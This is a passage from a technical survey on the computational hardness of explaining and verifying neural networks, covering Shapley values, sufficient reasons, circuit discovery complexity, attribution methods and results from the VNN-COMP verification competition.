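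For the majority vote on (1, 1, 0), the values are ⅓ for a, ⅓ for b and −⅙ for c. They add up to ½ because the probability of a 1 starts at ½ and ends at 1. In general, the sum is the output minus the share of all inputs that give 1. Anyone who can compute Shapley values exactly can therefore count the inputs that give 1. Here the output is 1 and the sum is ½, so half of the eight inputs, or four, give 1. Computing the values is thus #P-hard whenever counting those inputs is. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument for single-hidden-layer binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

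Some tools use the values of one reference input instead of random values, so the sum no longer gives a count. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this version is intractable for ReLU networks too.

Shapley values are averages, however, so sampling can estimate them. If the features are independent, we can draw a random order and random values, run the network just before and just after revealing the feature, and average the difference over many repeats. By Hoeffding's bound, about 74,000 pairs of runs give a value to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that no such shortcut exists for smallest sufficient reasons. A Shapley estimate near zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, because the feature may decide the outcome in rare cases. *Verified SHAP* (2026) develops provable bounds on the exact values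 instead of sampling.

### Models that are easier to explain

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. For yes/no decisions, it compares the sum with a threshold. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extended the ranking method for perceptrons to these models. A verifier bounds how far each feature could push the sum towards the threshold, only as precisely as needed to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many of the top features are needed. With 30 features, the search takes about five calls on the full model, compared with 30 for the one-pass method.

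They compared the results with the one-pass method on three data sets, trying the features either in the order listed or by sensitivity:

| Data set | Smallest reason | One pass, order as listed | One pass, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
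| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method always gave the shortest reasons but was slower on the home-equity data. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values, the computation took five to seven seconds. The verifier then confirmed only 31 percent of the resulting reasons on the credit data and 25 percent on the home-equity data.

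How much an additive structure helps depends on the inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that if each feature has a fixed number of possible values, finding a smallest sufficient reason or a smallest change takes polynomial time. If features can be any number in a range, checking a reason is coNP-complete, as for ordinary networks, because even a network with one input can be hard to analyze. Finding a smallest reason is still easier than for ordinary networks, since it needs only a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver. With a fixed number of values per feature, Shapley values for the raw sum also take polynomial time, because a feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the sum minus the average of that contribution. Shapley values for the yes/no decision are #P-hard to compute, because the threshold makes the features interact.

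Explaining a decision can be hard for a combination of models even when it is easy for each model alone. With the weights 30, 50 and 70, one perceptron can test whether a sum is at least 80 and another whether it is at most 80. Both output 1 only when the sum is exactly 80, so finding an input that makes both output 1 means solving subset sum. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for just two perceptrons that vote, and that finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five. A few decision trees are easier, because a computer can check every combination of their leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations.

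### Networks that output their own reasons

Developers can also train a network to output a reason with each decision. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues added a second output that scores every feature, and the features with high scores form the reason. During training, the software runs the network a second time with the other features altered. It penalizes the network if the decision changes or the reason is long.

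On handwritten digits, the reasons covered 1.4 percent of the pixels on average. When the researchers attacked the other pixels with small changes meant to flip the decision, the decision stayed the same for 99.3 percent of the reasons. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the reasons covered 0.46 percent of the pixels and took about 0.0001 seconds to produce. Anchors, a popular tool that explains finished networks, selected 20 percent of the pixels and took 119 seconds. But only 81 percent of the trained network's reasons withstood the attack, compared with 89 percent for Anchors. The network's accuracy also fell by 4.7 percentage points, and training takes about twice as much computation.

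This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern arbitrary networks and guaranteed answers. These reasons are not guaranteed to be as short as possible, and one that survives an attack may still fail on an input the attack missed.

### Does "hard to compute" mean "hard to understand"?

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another if questions about it fall into an easier complexity class. One objection is that interpretability depends on what people can understand. A computer can quickly find the smallest reason for a decision by a perceptron with 10,000 features, but a person would not learn much from a reason that lists 4,000 of them. Finding the smallest reason for a decision tree is NP-complete, yet anyone can follow the path to a leaf, and the features tested on that path form a sufficient reason. The ranking also depends on the question,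 since finding smallest reasons is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting is harder.

Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They test whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs, without claiming to have found the right definition, and it often does agree. By this measure, most questions are easier to answer for trees and perceptrons than for networks with hidden layers. Under a standard kind of assumption in parameterized complexity, it is also easier to determine whether a few changes to the input can flip a decision for limited-precision networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

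A stronger reply is that hardness limits whoever has to produce the explanation, however clearly they present it. This kind of explanation also seems to help people. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite experiments in which short conditions helped people predict a model's behaviour better than lists of scores did. Hardness is therefore a good reason not to promise explanations guaranteed to be the shortest for a type of model. Easiness is weaker evidence that the explanations will be useful, because an explanation that is quick to compute may still be too long to read.

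*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) also shows that whether sufficient reasons exist depends on both the model and the features an explanation may select. For example, a filter might accept a message because it contains no forbidden words. If an explanation has to be a passage from the message, no passage is a sufficient reason, because a forbidden word could always appear elsewhere.

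## How hard is it to find the part of a network behind a behaviour?

Explanations that name input features show what a decision depends on, but not how the network arrives at it. To learn how, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of units that reproduces the behaviour when the rest are removed or replaced. This search is called circuit discovery. Testing a proposed circuit on a known input takes a single run, but a network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets.

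### Removing a unit

Take a small alarm network whose input is 1 when there is smoke. Unit a passes the signal to unit b, unit c passes it to unit d, and the network outputs 1 if b or d is 1. With smoke, all four units are 1. Without smoke, all four are 0. Researchers can intervene on a unit in several ways:

- **Zeroing**, or zero-ablation, sets its output to 0. With smoke, zeroing a also turns off b, but the alarm still sounds because of d.
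- **Clamping** sets it to some chosen value. Clamping b to 1 sounds the alarm without smoke.
- **Patching** gives it the value it had in another run. Copying b from a run with smoke into a run without smoke sounds the alarm too. Some researchers patch in the average over many runs instead.

Many researchers distrust zeroing because a unit may never output 0 in normal use, so the rest of the network receives an input that never occurred in training. Patched values come from real runs, but a mixture of values from two runs may never occur naturally.

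The alarm has two separate circuits, {a, b} and {c, d}, and either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the incompleteness of published circuits to "or" arrangements like this one, because a search can stop after finding one path.

### The main hardness results

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned these searches into precise problems. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are the ReLU networks of the earlier sections, with a yes/no output. Their questions, with the answers for the alarm network when there is smoke, are:

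- **Sufficient circuit:** do at most k units reproduce the output on their own? Two are enough, not counting the input and output units.
- **Ablation:** does zeroing at most k units change the output? It takes two, one from each chain.
- **Clamping:** does setting at most k units to a given value change the output? For the value 0, the answer is the same as for ablation.
- **Patching:** can copying at most k units from this run into other runs reproduce this run's output there? Copying b is enough.
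- **Necessary circuit:** do some k units include a member of every sufficient circuit? The set {a, c} does.
- **Robustness:** does the output survive the zeroing of any k units from a given group? It survives the loss of any one unit, but not of any two.
- **Counting:** how many sufficient circuits are there? Seven of the 16 subsets of {a, b, c, d} work.

Each question has a local version, about known inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

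| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit with at most k units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same, with no superfluous units | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablation, clamping or patching of at most k units | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit with at most k units | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness to the loss of any k units | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
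| Counting sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit, sufficient or patched | Polynomial time | Open |
| Units that respond to a concept | Polynomial time | Open |

(Π₂ᵖ is to Σ₂ᵖ what coNP is to NP.)

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem. Given a table of who knows whom and a number k, Adolfi and colleagues build a network with four layers:

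1. One input unit, with the value 1.
2. One unit for each person, which copies the input.
3. One unit for each pair of acquaintances, which computes max(0, x + y − 1) from the units of the two people. It is 1 only if the circuit keeps both of them.
4. An output unit, which gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are 1.

A circuit that still outputs 1 has to keep k(k − 1)/2 pairs and everyone in them. Those pairs include at least k people, and exactly k only if those k all know one another. So a circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exists exactly when there is a clique of size k.

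Suppose k is 3 and there are four people. If Ann, Bob and Cleo all know one another and Cleo also knows Dan, the network has ten units, and eight are enough: three people, three pairs, the input and the output. If instead the four people form a ring, each knowing only the two beside them, the network again has ten units, but the smallest circuit has nine because any three acquainted pairs involve all four people.

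### Shallow networks and small circuits

The same proof shows that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, like the clique problem, even when the network's depth, weights and number of inputs and the size of the circuit are all small at once. The networks in the proof always have four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1, and the output threshold and the size of the requested circuit depend only on k. Patching is hard for W[2], a class that contains W[1] and is probably larger.

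Limiting the total number of units helps, but only because a computer can then try every subset, of which there are about a million for twenty units.

### Why faithfulness on all inputs is harder

Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on a known input. Checking it on all inputs means deciding whether the circuit and the network ever give different outputs, which is a verification problem. Deciding whether some subset of units works for every input has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

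Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global problem is complete for this class. Their proof uses networks that output 1 on every input. Each network checks a list of cases that together cover all possibilities, and the smallest circuit keeps the fewest cases that still cover all possibilities. For example, if the cases are "p", "not p and q", "not p and not q" and "not p", the smallest circuit needs only "p" and "not p".

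The difference matters in practice because local problems in NP can be efficiently translated into 3-SAT formulas, for which excellent solvers exist. The global problem has no efficient translation unless the two classes are equal. Adolfi and colleagues also think the gap partly explains what other researchers call interpretability illusions, where a circuit matches the network on test data but fails elsewhere.

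### Approximation and open cases

Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't remove the hardness. For sufficient and necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out five kinds of polynomial-time method, under standard assumptions:

- methods whose answer exceeds the smallest size by at most a fixed number of units
- methods that can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, given more time
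- methods that are wrong on only a small number of problem instances
- methods that make random choices and are right with high probability on every instance
- methods that are always right and usually fast

These results do not rule out every method that is approximate or sometimes wrong. They rule out methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum size, however small, but not one that always finds a circuit at most, say, three times the minimum size. For necessary circuits, though, the proof rules out every constant factor. The result about rare mistakes covers only algorithms that fail on very few instances of each size, so it does not rule out a method that fails on one network in a thousand, which would make far more mistakes.

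The exact complexity class of the global versions of ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits is unknown, but it lies between NP-hard and Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty of finding a circuit without superfluous units, when its size doesn't matter, is also unknown, even for one input.

The one-pass method that finds minimal sufficient reasons doesn't guarantee such a circuit, because a unit can suppress the behaviour. Removing some helpful units may break the behaviour, and then removing a unit that suppresses it may restore it.

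### Quasi-minimal circuits

In a minimal circuit, every unit is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops working without it. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour and comes with at least one known breaking point, but its other units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues find one by binary search:

1. Put the units in any order, for example with those that seem least important first.
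2. Consider the networks that remain after removing the first 0, 1, 2, … units. The full network shows the behaviour, and the network with everything removed does not.
3. Run the network halfway between the last known success and the first known failure, and mark it as a success or a failure.
4. Repeat until a success and a failure are next to each other. The successful network is the circuit, and the one unit that separates the two is the breaking point.

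Suppose eight hidden units contribute 1, 1, 3, −4, 1, 4, 2 and 2 to a sum, and the network outputs 1 if the sum is at least 6.

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining sum | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The search tests removing four units (sum 9, success), then six (sum 4, failure), then five (sum 8, success). After these three runs it returns the last three units, with the sixth unit as the breaking point. This circuit is not minimal, because one of the last two units could be removed and the remaining 4 + 2 would still reach 6. In the table, removing three units breaks the behaviour, and also removing the fourth, the opposing unit that contributes −4, restores it.

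Each forward pass halves the remaining range, so the search takes about 20 passes for a network with a million units and about 30 for one with a billion. The same search works for patching, where it finds a set of units that carries a behaviour over to other runs, and one unit in the set without which the set no longer does so.

A quasi-minimal circuit is useful for studying a network or intervening on it. The circuit can be run on its own for that input, and removing its breaking point is certain to stop it from working. But this certainty covers only the isolated circuit. In the alarm network, removing units in the order a, b, c, d gives the circuit {c, d} with breaking point c. Zeroing c in the full network does not change the output, because a and b still sound the alarm.

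This method helps little with predicting a network's output. It starts from an input whose output can already be found with one forward pass, and the circuit comes with no guarantee for any other input. The circuit may also contain almost the whole network, and removing parts in a different order may produce a different circuit.

### Other questions with fast answers

Finding units that respond to a concept is also easy. Given 500 pictures with dogs, 500 without and a threshold, a computer runs the network on all 1,000 and lists the units that reach the threshold on every dog picture and on none of the others. This takes 1,000 forward passes and one comparison per unit per picture. A listed unit may not affect the output, but zeroing it and rerunning the network would show whether it does on those pictures.

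Checking robustness is manageable when the group of units is small. With 20 units, there are about a million subsets to zero, and testing each takes one run of the network per input. For robustness across all inputs, the results table in Adolfi and colleagues' paper lists a fast algorithm only if the number of inputs is also small.

### What the heuristics cost

Researchers usually estimate how much each connection between units matters and keep the most important ones, rather than search for a provably smallest circuit. The most direct method patches one connection at a time and measures the change in the output, so each example needs one run per connection. Arthur Conmy and colleagues' program ACDC works similarly, deleting a component if this has a small enough effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a polynomial-time procedure like this is unlikely to find minimal circuits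 but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why it often gives interesting results that contain superfluous parts or vary between settings.

Patching every connection quickly becomes impractical. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single units. But two layers with 30,000 features each have 900 million possible connections, and patching them all at 1,000 runs per second takes over ten days for a single example.

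Gradient-based attribution estimates each unit's effect on the output instead of measuring it with separate runs. It multiplies the change in a unit's value between two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. One backward pass computes the gradients for all units. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes EAP-IG as the best method of this kind and reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass per example, regardless of the number of connections.

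The estimate can be badly wrong where a ReLU unit switches. Suppose the output is max(0, u − 5), and u is 4 in this run and 7 in the other. The gradient at 4 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but patching u to 7 raises the output by 2. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients at points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔ and the estimate is ⅔ · 3 = 2, which is correct. Using more points takes more passes.

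Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, runs the network once per example and records the activity without intervening on it. Then it fits a regression that predicts each unit's activity as a weighted sum of the activity in earlier layers, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. The connections that remain form the circuit. The method needs no backward pass, but the work of the regression grows with the square of the number of places in the network it covers, so the method is guaranteed to save computation only if the texts are long enough.

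The comparison used 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. A method's error is the number of connections that must be added to or deleted from the circuit it finds to get the true circuit.

| Method | Passes per example | Mean error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | One forward pass per connection | Not tested | Not tested |
| EAP (plain gradient attribution) | Forward and backward passes | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
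| EAP-IG | Two forward, one backward | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | One forward, then a regression | 3.16 | 16.3 s |

For each of the three methods, between 72 and 81 percent of errors were missed connections. CircuitLasso's time advantage grew on larger models. It took 107 seconds to find features related to gender in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion weights, while an intervention-based method took 908.

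However, a regression can't distinguish causes from coincidences. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably from sentences in the data that contain both, and warn against reading the regression weights as exact causal effects. Still, on a grammar test, their circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found by the intervention-based method.

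### Do the circuits stay the same?

A circuit that depends on the choice of examples may reflect those examples more than the network. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues, who found that EAP-IG's circuits change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased, and Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores depend on details of the evaluation.

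Anani and colleagues make any discovery method more stable by running it on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In their standard setting for images, each example is left out of a subset with probability 0.6, and they keep a unit only if more than 95 percent of the runs select it. Replacing one example can change only the runs that include it, and each run includes it with probability 0.4. The share of runs that select the unit can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from more than 95 to more than 55 percent, so a majority still select it. This guarantee covers r changes if 0.6ʳ is at least 0.55, which here allows only one change. With larger sets of examples, a higher deletion probability is possible, and the guarantee then covers up to 59 changes. The shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

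Most of the work can be stored and reused, so the 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. This makes the method practical for ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 45 million weights, and for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million. On a task that tests whether GPT-2 Small completes a range of years with a later year, the stable circuit used 1 percent of the connections and the ordinary circuit used 4 percent, with the same accuracy.

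The results on images are harder to interpret. For each type of object, Anani and colleagues kept only the circuit and measured how often it recognized pictures of that object. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the stable circuits were right 94 percent of the time and the full network 7 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept. But a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would also get every crocodile right, and a circuit that succeeds where the network fails is a poor guide to the network's behaviour. The guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, not its faithfulness to the network.

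### Circuits with proofs of faithfulness

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to guarantee a circuit's faithfulness over a continuous region around given inputs. They put a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. Their program starts from the full network, tries removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal that passes this check.

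They compared this with a version of the procedure that checks only sampled inputs. The components are units in the digit classifier and filters (groups of units that share weights) in the others. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Data set | Sampled: size, time | Sampled: robust | Verified: size, time | Verified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
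| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s | 100% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s | 100% |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, so most of the sampled circuits failed because they lacked a few components. Finding a verified circuit took between three and 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one. Hadad and colleagues ran similar tests on the values that replace the removed units. Circuits found by using zeros or averages as replacements kept the output within the tolerance for every possible replacement value only 33 to 63 percent of the time.

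They also distinguish four grades of minimality, using an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (1 if x₁ and x₂ differ), and v₆ = 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ adds nothing, the output always equals x₂.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Checks for n components |
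|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six: v₁ is a breaking point, v₆ is not | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃}, though v₂ and v₃ can go together | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | n, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | No fast method known |

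The condition in the third row does not always hold, but a stricter test of faithfulness can enforce it. A circuit passes this test only if it is faithful for every value that the removed units could take, including mixtures of values from different inputs. If a circuit passes, putting a removed unit back only gives it one of the values already covered, so the larger circuit passes too.

Under the same condition, blocking sets give the smallest circuit, or at least a lower bound on its size. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the behaviour, and every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. In the alarm network, the smallest blocking sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The smallest sets that include a member of each are {a, b} and {c, d}, which are the two circuits. A network with 100 components has 166,750 groups of up to three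 components. Hadad and colleagues checked no groups larger than three, which gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the simple one-at-a-time procedure had already found a circuit whose size matched the bound, so that circuit was the smallest possible.

### Do the theorems apply to real searches?

Adolfi and colleagues' theorems are about multilayer perceptrons, while most circuit research is about transformers. They argue that the hardness carries over to searches among a transformer's individual units, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. It's less clear what the theorems imply for coarser searches. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 perceptron blocks, so a circuit made of these components is a subset of 156 things. There are about 10⁴⁷ such subsets, but a theorem about how the work grows with the number of units doesn't settle how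 hard this one search is.

The results on approximation partly answer another objection, that nobody needs the exact smallest circuit, because they also rule out several ways of coming close to the smallest size. They don't cover circuits that only approximately reproduce the behaviour, which researchers accept when a circuit preserves most of a network's performance. Adolfi and colleagues list this case as a question for future work.

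The hardest objection to answer is that the proofs use networks designed to encode cliques, and trained networks may be easier. For example, many trained networks contain redundant paths, which make it easier to find some working circuit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a search may then return any of several circuits for the same behaviour, each a competing explanation. They also think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy, because popular heuristics disagree with one another and often return unfaithful circuits. This evidence is indirect, since a heuristic can fail on an easy problem. Hadad and colleagues' lower bounds are more direct evidence, and they show that a simple search finds the smallest circuit in at least some small image classifiers.

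## Are trained networks as hard to analyze as the worst case?

Mathematicians designed the hard networks in the earlier sections to encode formulas, cliques or other puzzles, so trained networks might be much easier to analyze. No one has proved whether they are, but researchers have tested how fragile the hard networks are, and every year they run verification programs on trained ones.

### Noise does not make every hard network easy

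Soltanalian's network for a 3-SAT formula has four units per clause, with exactly matched weights such as ⅔ and −1. Training would almost never produce such exact values. If the hardness depended on them, a little random noise in the weights would remove it, and trained networks might be easy to analyze for that reason alone.

Smoothed analysis is a way to test this idea. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice although some inputs make it take exponentially many steps. An opponent picks the worst instance they can find, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. For a version of the simplex method, this average is polynomial whatever the opponent picks, so a small random change is usually enough to escape the bad inputs.

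In July 2026, Soltanalian proved that adding small random errors to a network's weights probably doesn't make exact verification easy. Every weight and constant receives its own random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, while the input set and the threshold stay the same. If some verifier always gave the right answer, and its average running time over the noise were polynomial for every starting network, then NP would lie inside BPP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with rare errors. Most theorists believe that NP does not lie inside BPP. The proof works at σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and needs only one hidden layer whose units read at most three inputs each.

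The difficulty in the proof is that noise could change the right answer. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the network's highest output is 333.3 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 333.0 if the best assignment leaves one clause false. The network has up to 14,004 weights and constants, and the noise in all of them together can shift the output by up to about 9 on average, which could easily erase the difference of 0.3.

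Soltanalian therefore started from a version of Håstad's theorem in which every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 1,000 clauses, the highest output is now either 333.3 or at most 300, and a threshold of 316.7 is 16.7 from both. The shift from the noise is a sum of thousands of independent contributions, so it is rarely far from its average, and the chance that it reaches 16.7 is below 10⁻⁵⁴. With a million clauses, the margin and the typical shift are both a thousand times as large, so the same noise level works for networks of every size. If the gap had a fixed size, the noise would have to shrink as the network grew.

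A verifier that was fast on average could then solve the original problem. The procedure translates the formula into a network, adds the noise, runs the verifier, and stops if it takes 100 times its expected time. The answer is wrong about 2 percent of the time, and repeating the procedure makes errors as rare as desired.

Soltanalian also measured the effect of noise on networks made of copies of the eight-clause formulas F and G, each copy with its own variables. At σ = 0.042, which is 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer stayed correct in about 70 percent of cases with one copy and 99 percent with 128 copies. At σ = 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the highest output in one direction, and adding copies no longer brought the figure close to 100 percent.

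The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and noise of 0.0005 leaves the formula encoded in it intact. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict how long verifiers take on networks trained on data. Fast algorithms may exist for networks that training has given comfortable margins. The theorem therefore rules out only one explanation of why trained networks might be easy to analyze, which is that small noise destroys the hard cases. Some other hardness proofs are less robust to noise. For example, the width-4 networks that read an assignment from the digits of a single input multiply every error by 4 per digit, so noise of 0.0005 would corrupt all but the first few digits.

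### Branch and bound

The strongest verifiers all use branch and bound. They split the problem into cases by whether a ReLU unit is on or off and quickly compute a bound for each case, for example with α-CROWN. They discard every case whose bound proves the property and split the others again.

The program can also prove that the output of Bollig's first toy network, D + E − H, never exceeds 1.2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. As before, splitting on D = max(0, x − y) leaves one case to settle, with D on and a bound of 1.5. The program then splits this case on E = max(0, y). With E on, H = max(0, −y) is off, and the output is (x − y) + y = x. With E off, H is −y, and the output is again x. Since x is at most 1, this completes the proof.

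The proof needed three final cases, although three units have eight possible on/off combinations. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 0.8, the program would have tried promising inputs during the search, found that (1, 0) gives an output of 1, and stopped with that counterexample.

The method's speed depends on how early the program can discard cases, and better bounds let it discard them earlier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for every case. It attaches each "on" or "off" condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, so a graphics processor can handle up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from 3-SAT programs. It records combinations of on and off that it has proved impossible and skips every later case that contains one of them.

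Memory is often the practical limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units took up about 4 gigabytes, and computing bounds for the layer took 27 gigabytes. They split the weights between two processors, which lowered peak memory use by a third or more on wide networks without changing the bounds. But during branching, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each unit, and this method doesn't split those slopes.

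### What verifiers achieve on trained networks

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Teams choose among rented machines of equal cost, and the leading teams in 2026 used a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of the questions came from one benchmark with tiny networks, and without it the share is 91 percent.

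The table shows some of the benchmarks, with the average time limit per question.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas (not trained) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
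| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a classifier for large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Katz and colleagues studied the aircraft networks in 2017, when the questions took between seconds and days and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now answer all 186 questions within two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN needs only about two seconds for many of them. It also won the 2025 competition, with 2,575 answers on 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), compared with 24 benchmarks in 2026. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions. Two researchers at Stony Brook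 University developed it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Size explains little of the difficulty. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights than VGGNet-16, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of the questions about them. Difficulty depends more on how many units can switch within the input set and how closely the bounds follow the network's curved operations, such as the softmax in a transformer. Many questions are easy by these measures. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds once without branching, answered 46 percent of all questions.

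Four verifiers solved all 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Good 3-SAT programs also solve random formulas of this size easily, so the computation is still feasible.

The percentages understate the share of easy questions in the photograph and transformer benchmarks, because the organizers removed questions that a simple bounding method could already answer. They also removed nearly all transformer questions with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly answered "safe" would mostly go unnoticed. One low-ranked verifier, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer questions, though it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 questions. On the other hand, people often simplified the networks first. The transformers have two or three layers, and an object detector has a much smaller core than the original.

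Proofs that assume exact arithmetic can also fail on a real computer. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic, returns 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at 15.000003 in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper also tests eight programs that verify code and account for rounding, using 912 examples with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the programs answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent wrongly, and reached no result on the rest.

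### How far this is from a language model

VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition. Llama-2-7B has about 50 times as many weights as VGGNet-16, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, or about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The leading laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models.

The properties to be checked are a bigger obstacle than the size of the networks. The check on VGGNet-16 tested whether small changes to a particular photograph, in anything from one pixel to all of them, could change the network's answer. Most other image benchmarks also test small changes to one picture at a time. The aircraft networks have to give acceptable advice across whole ranges of encounters. Other checks test whether a network's predictions for a power grid break physical limits by too much, or whether a larger input always leads to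 a larger output. All of these properties have short mathematical descriptions, unlike "the agent never deceives its user".

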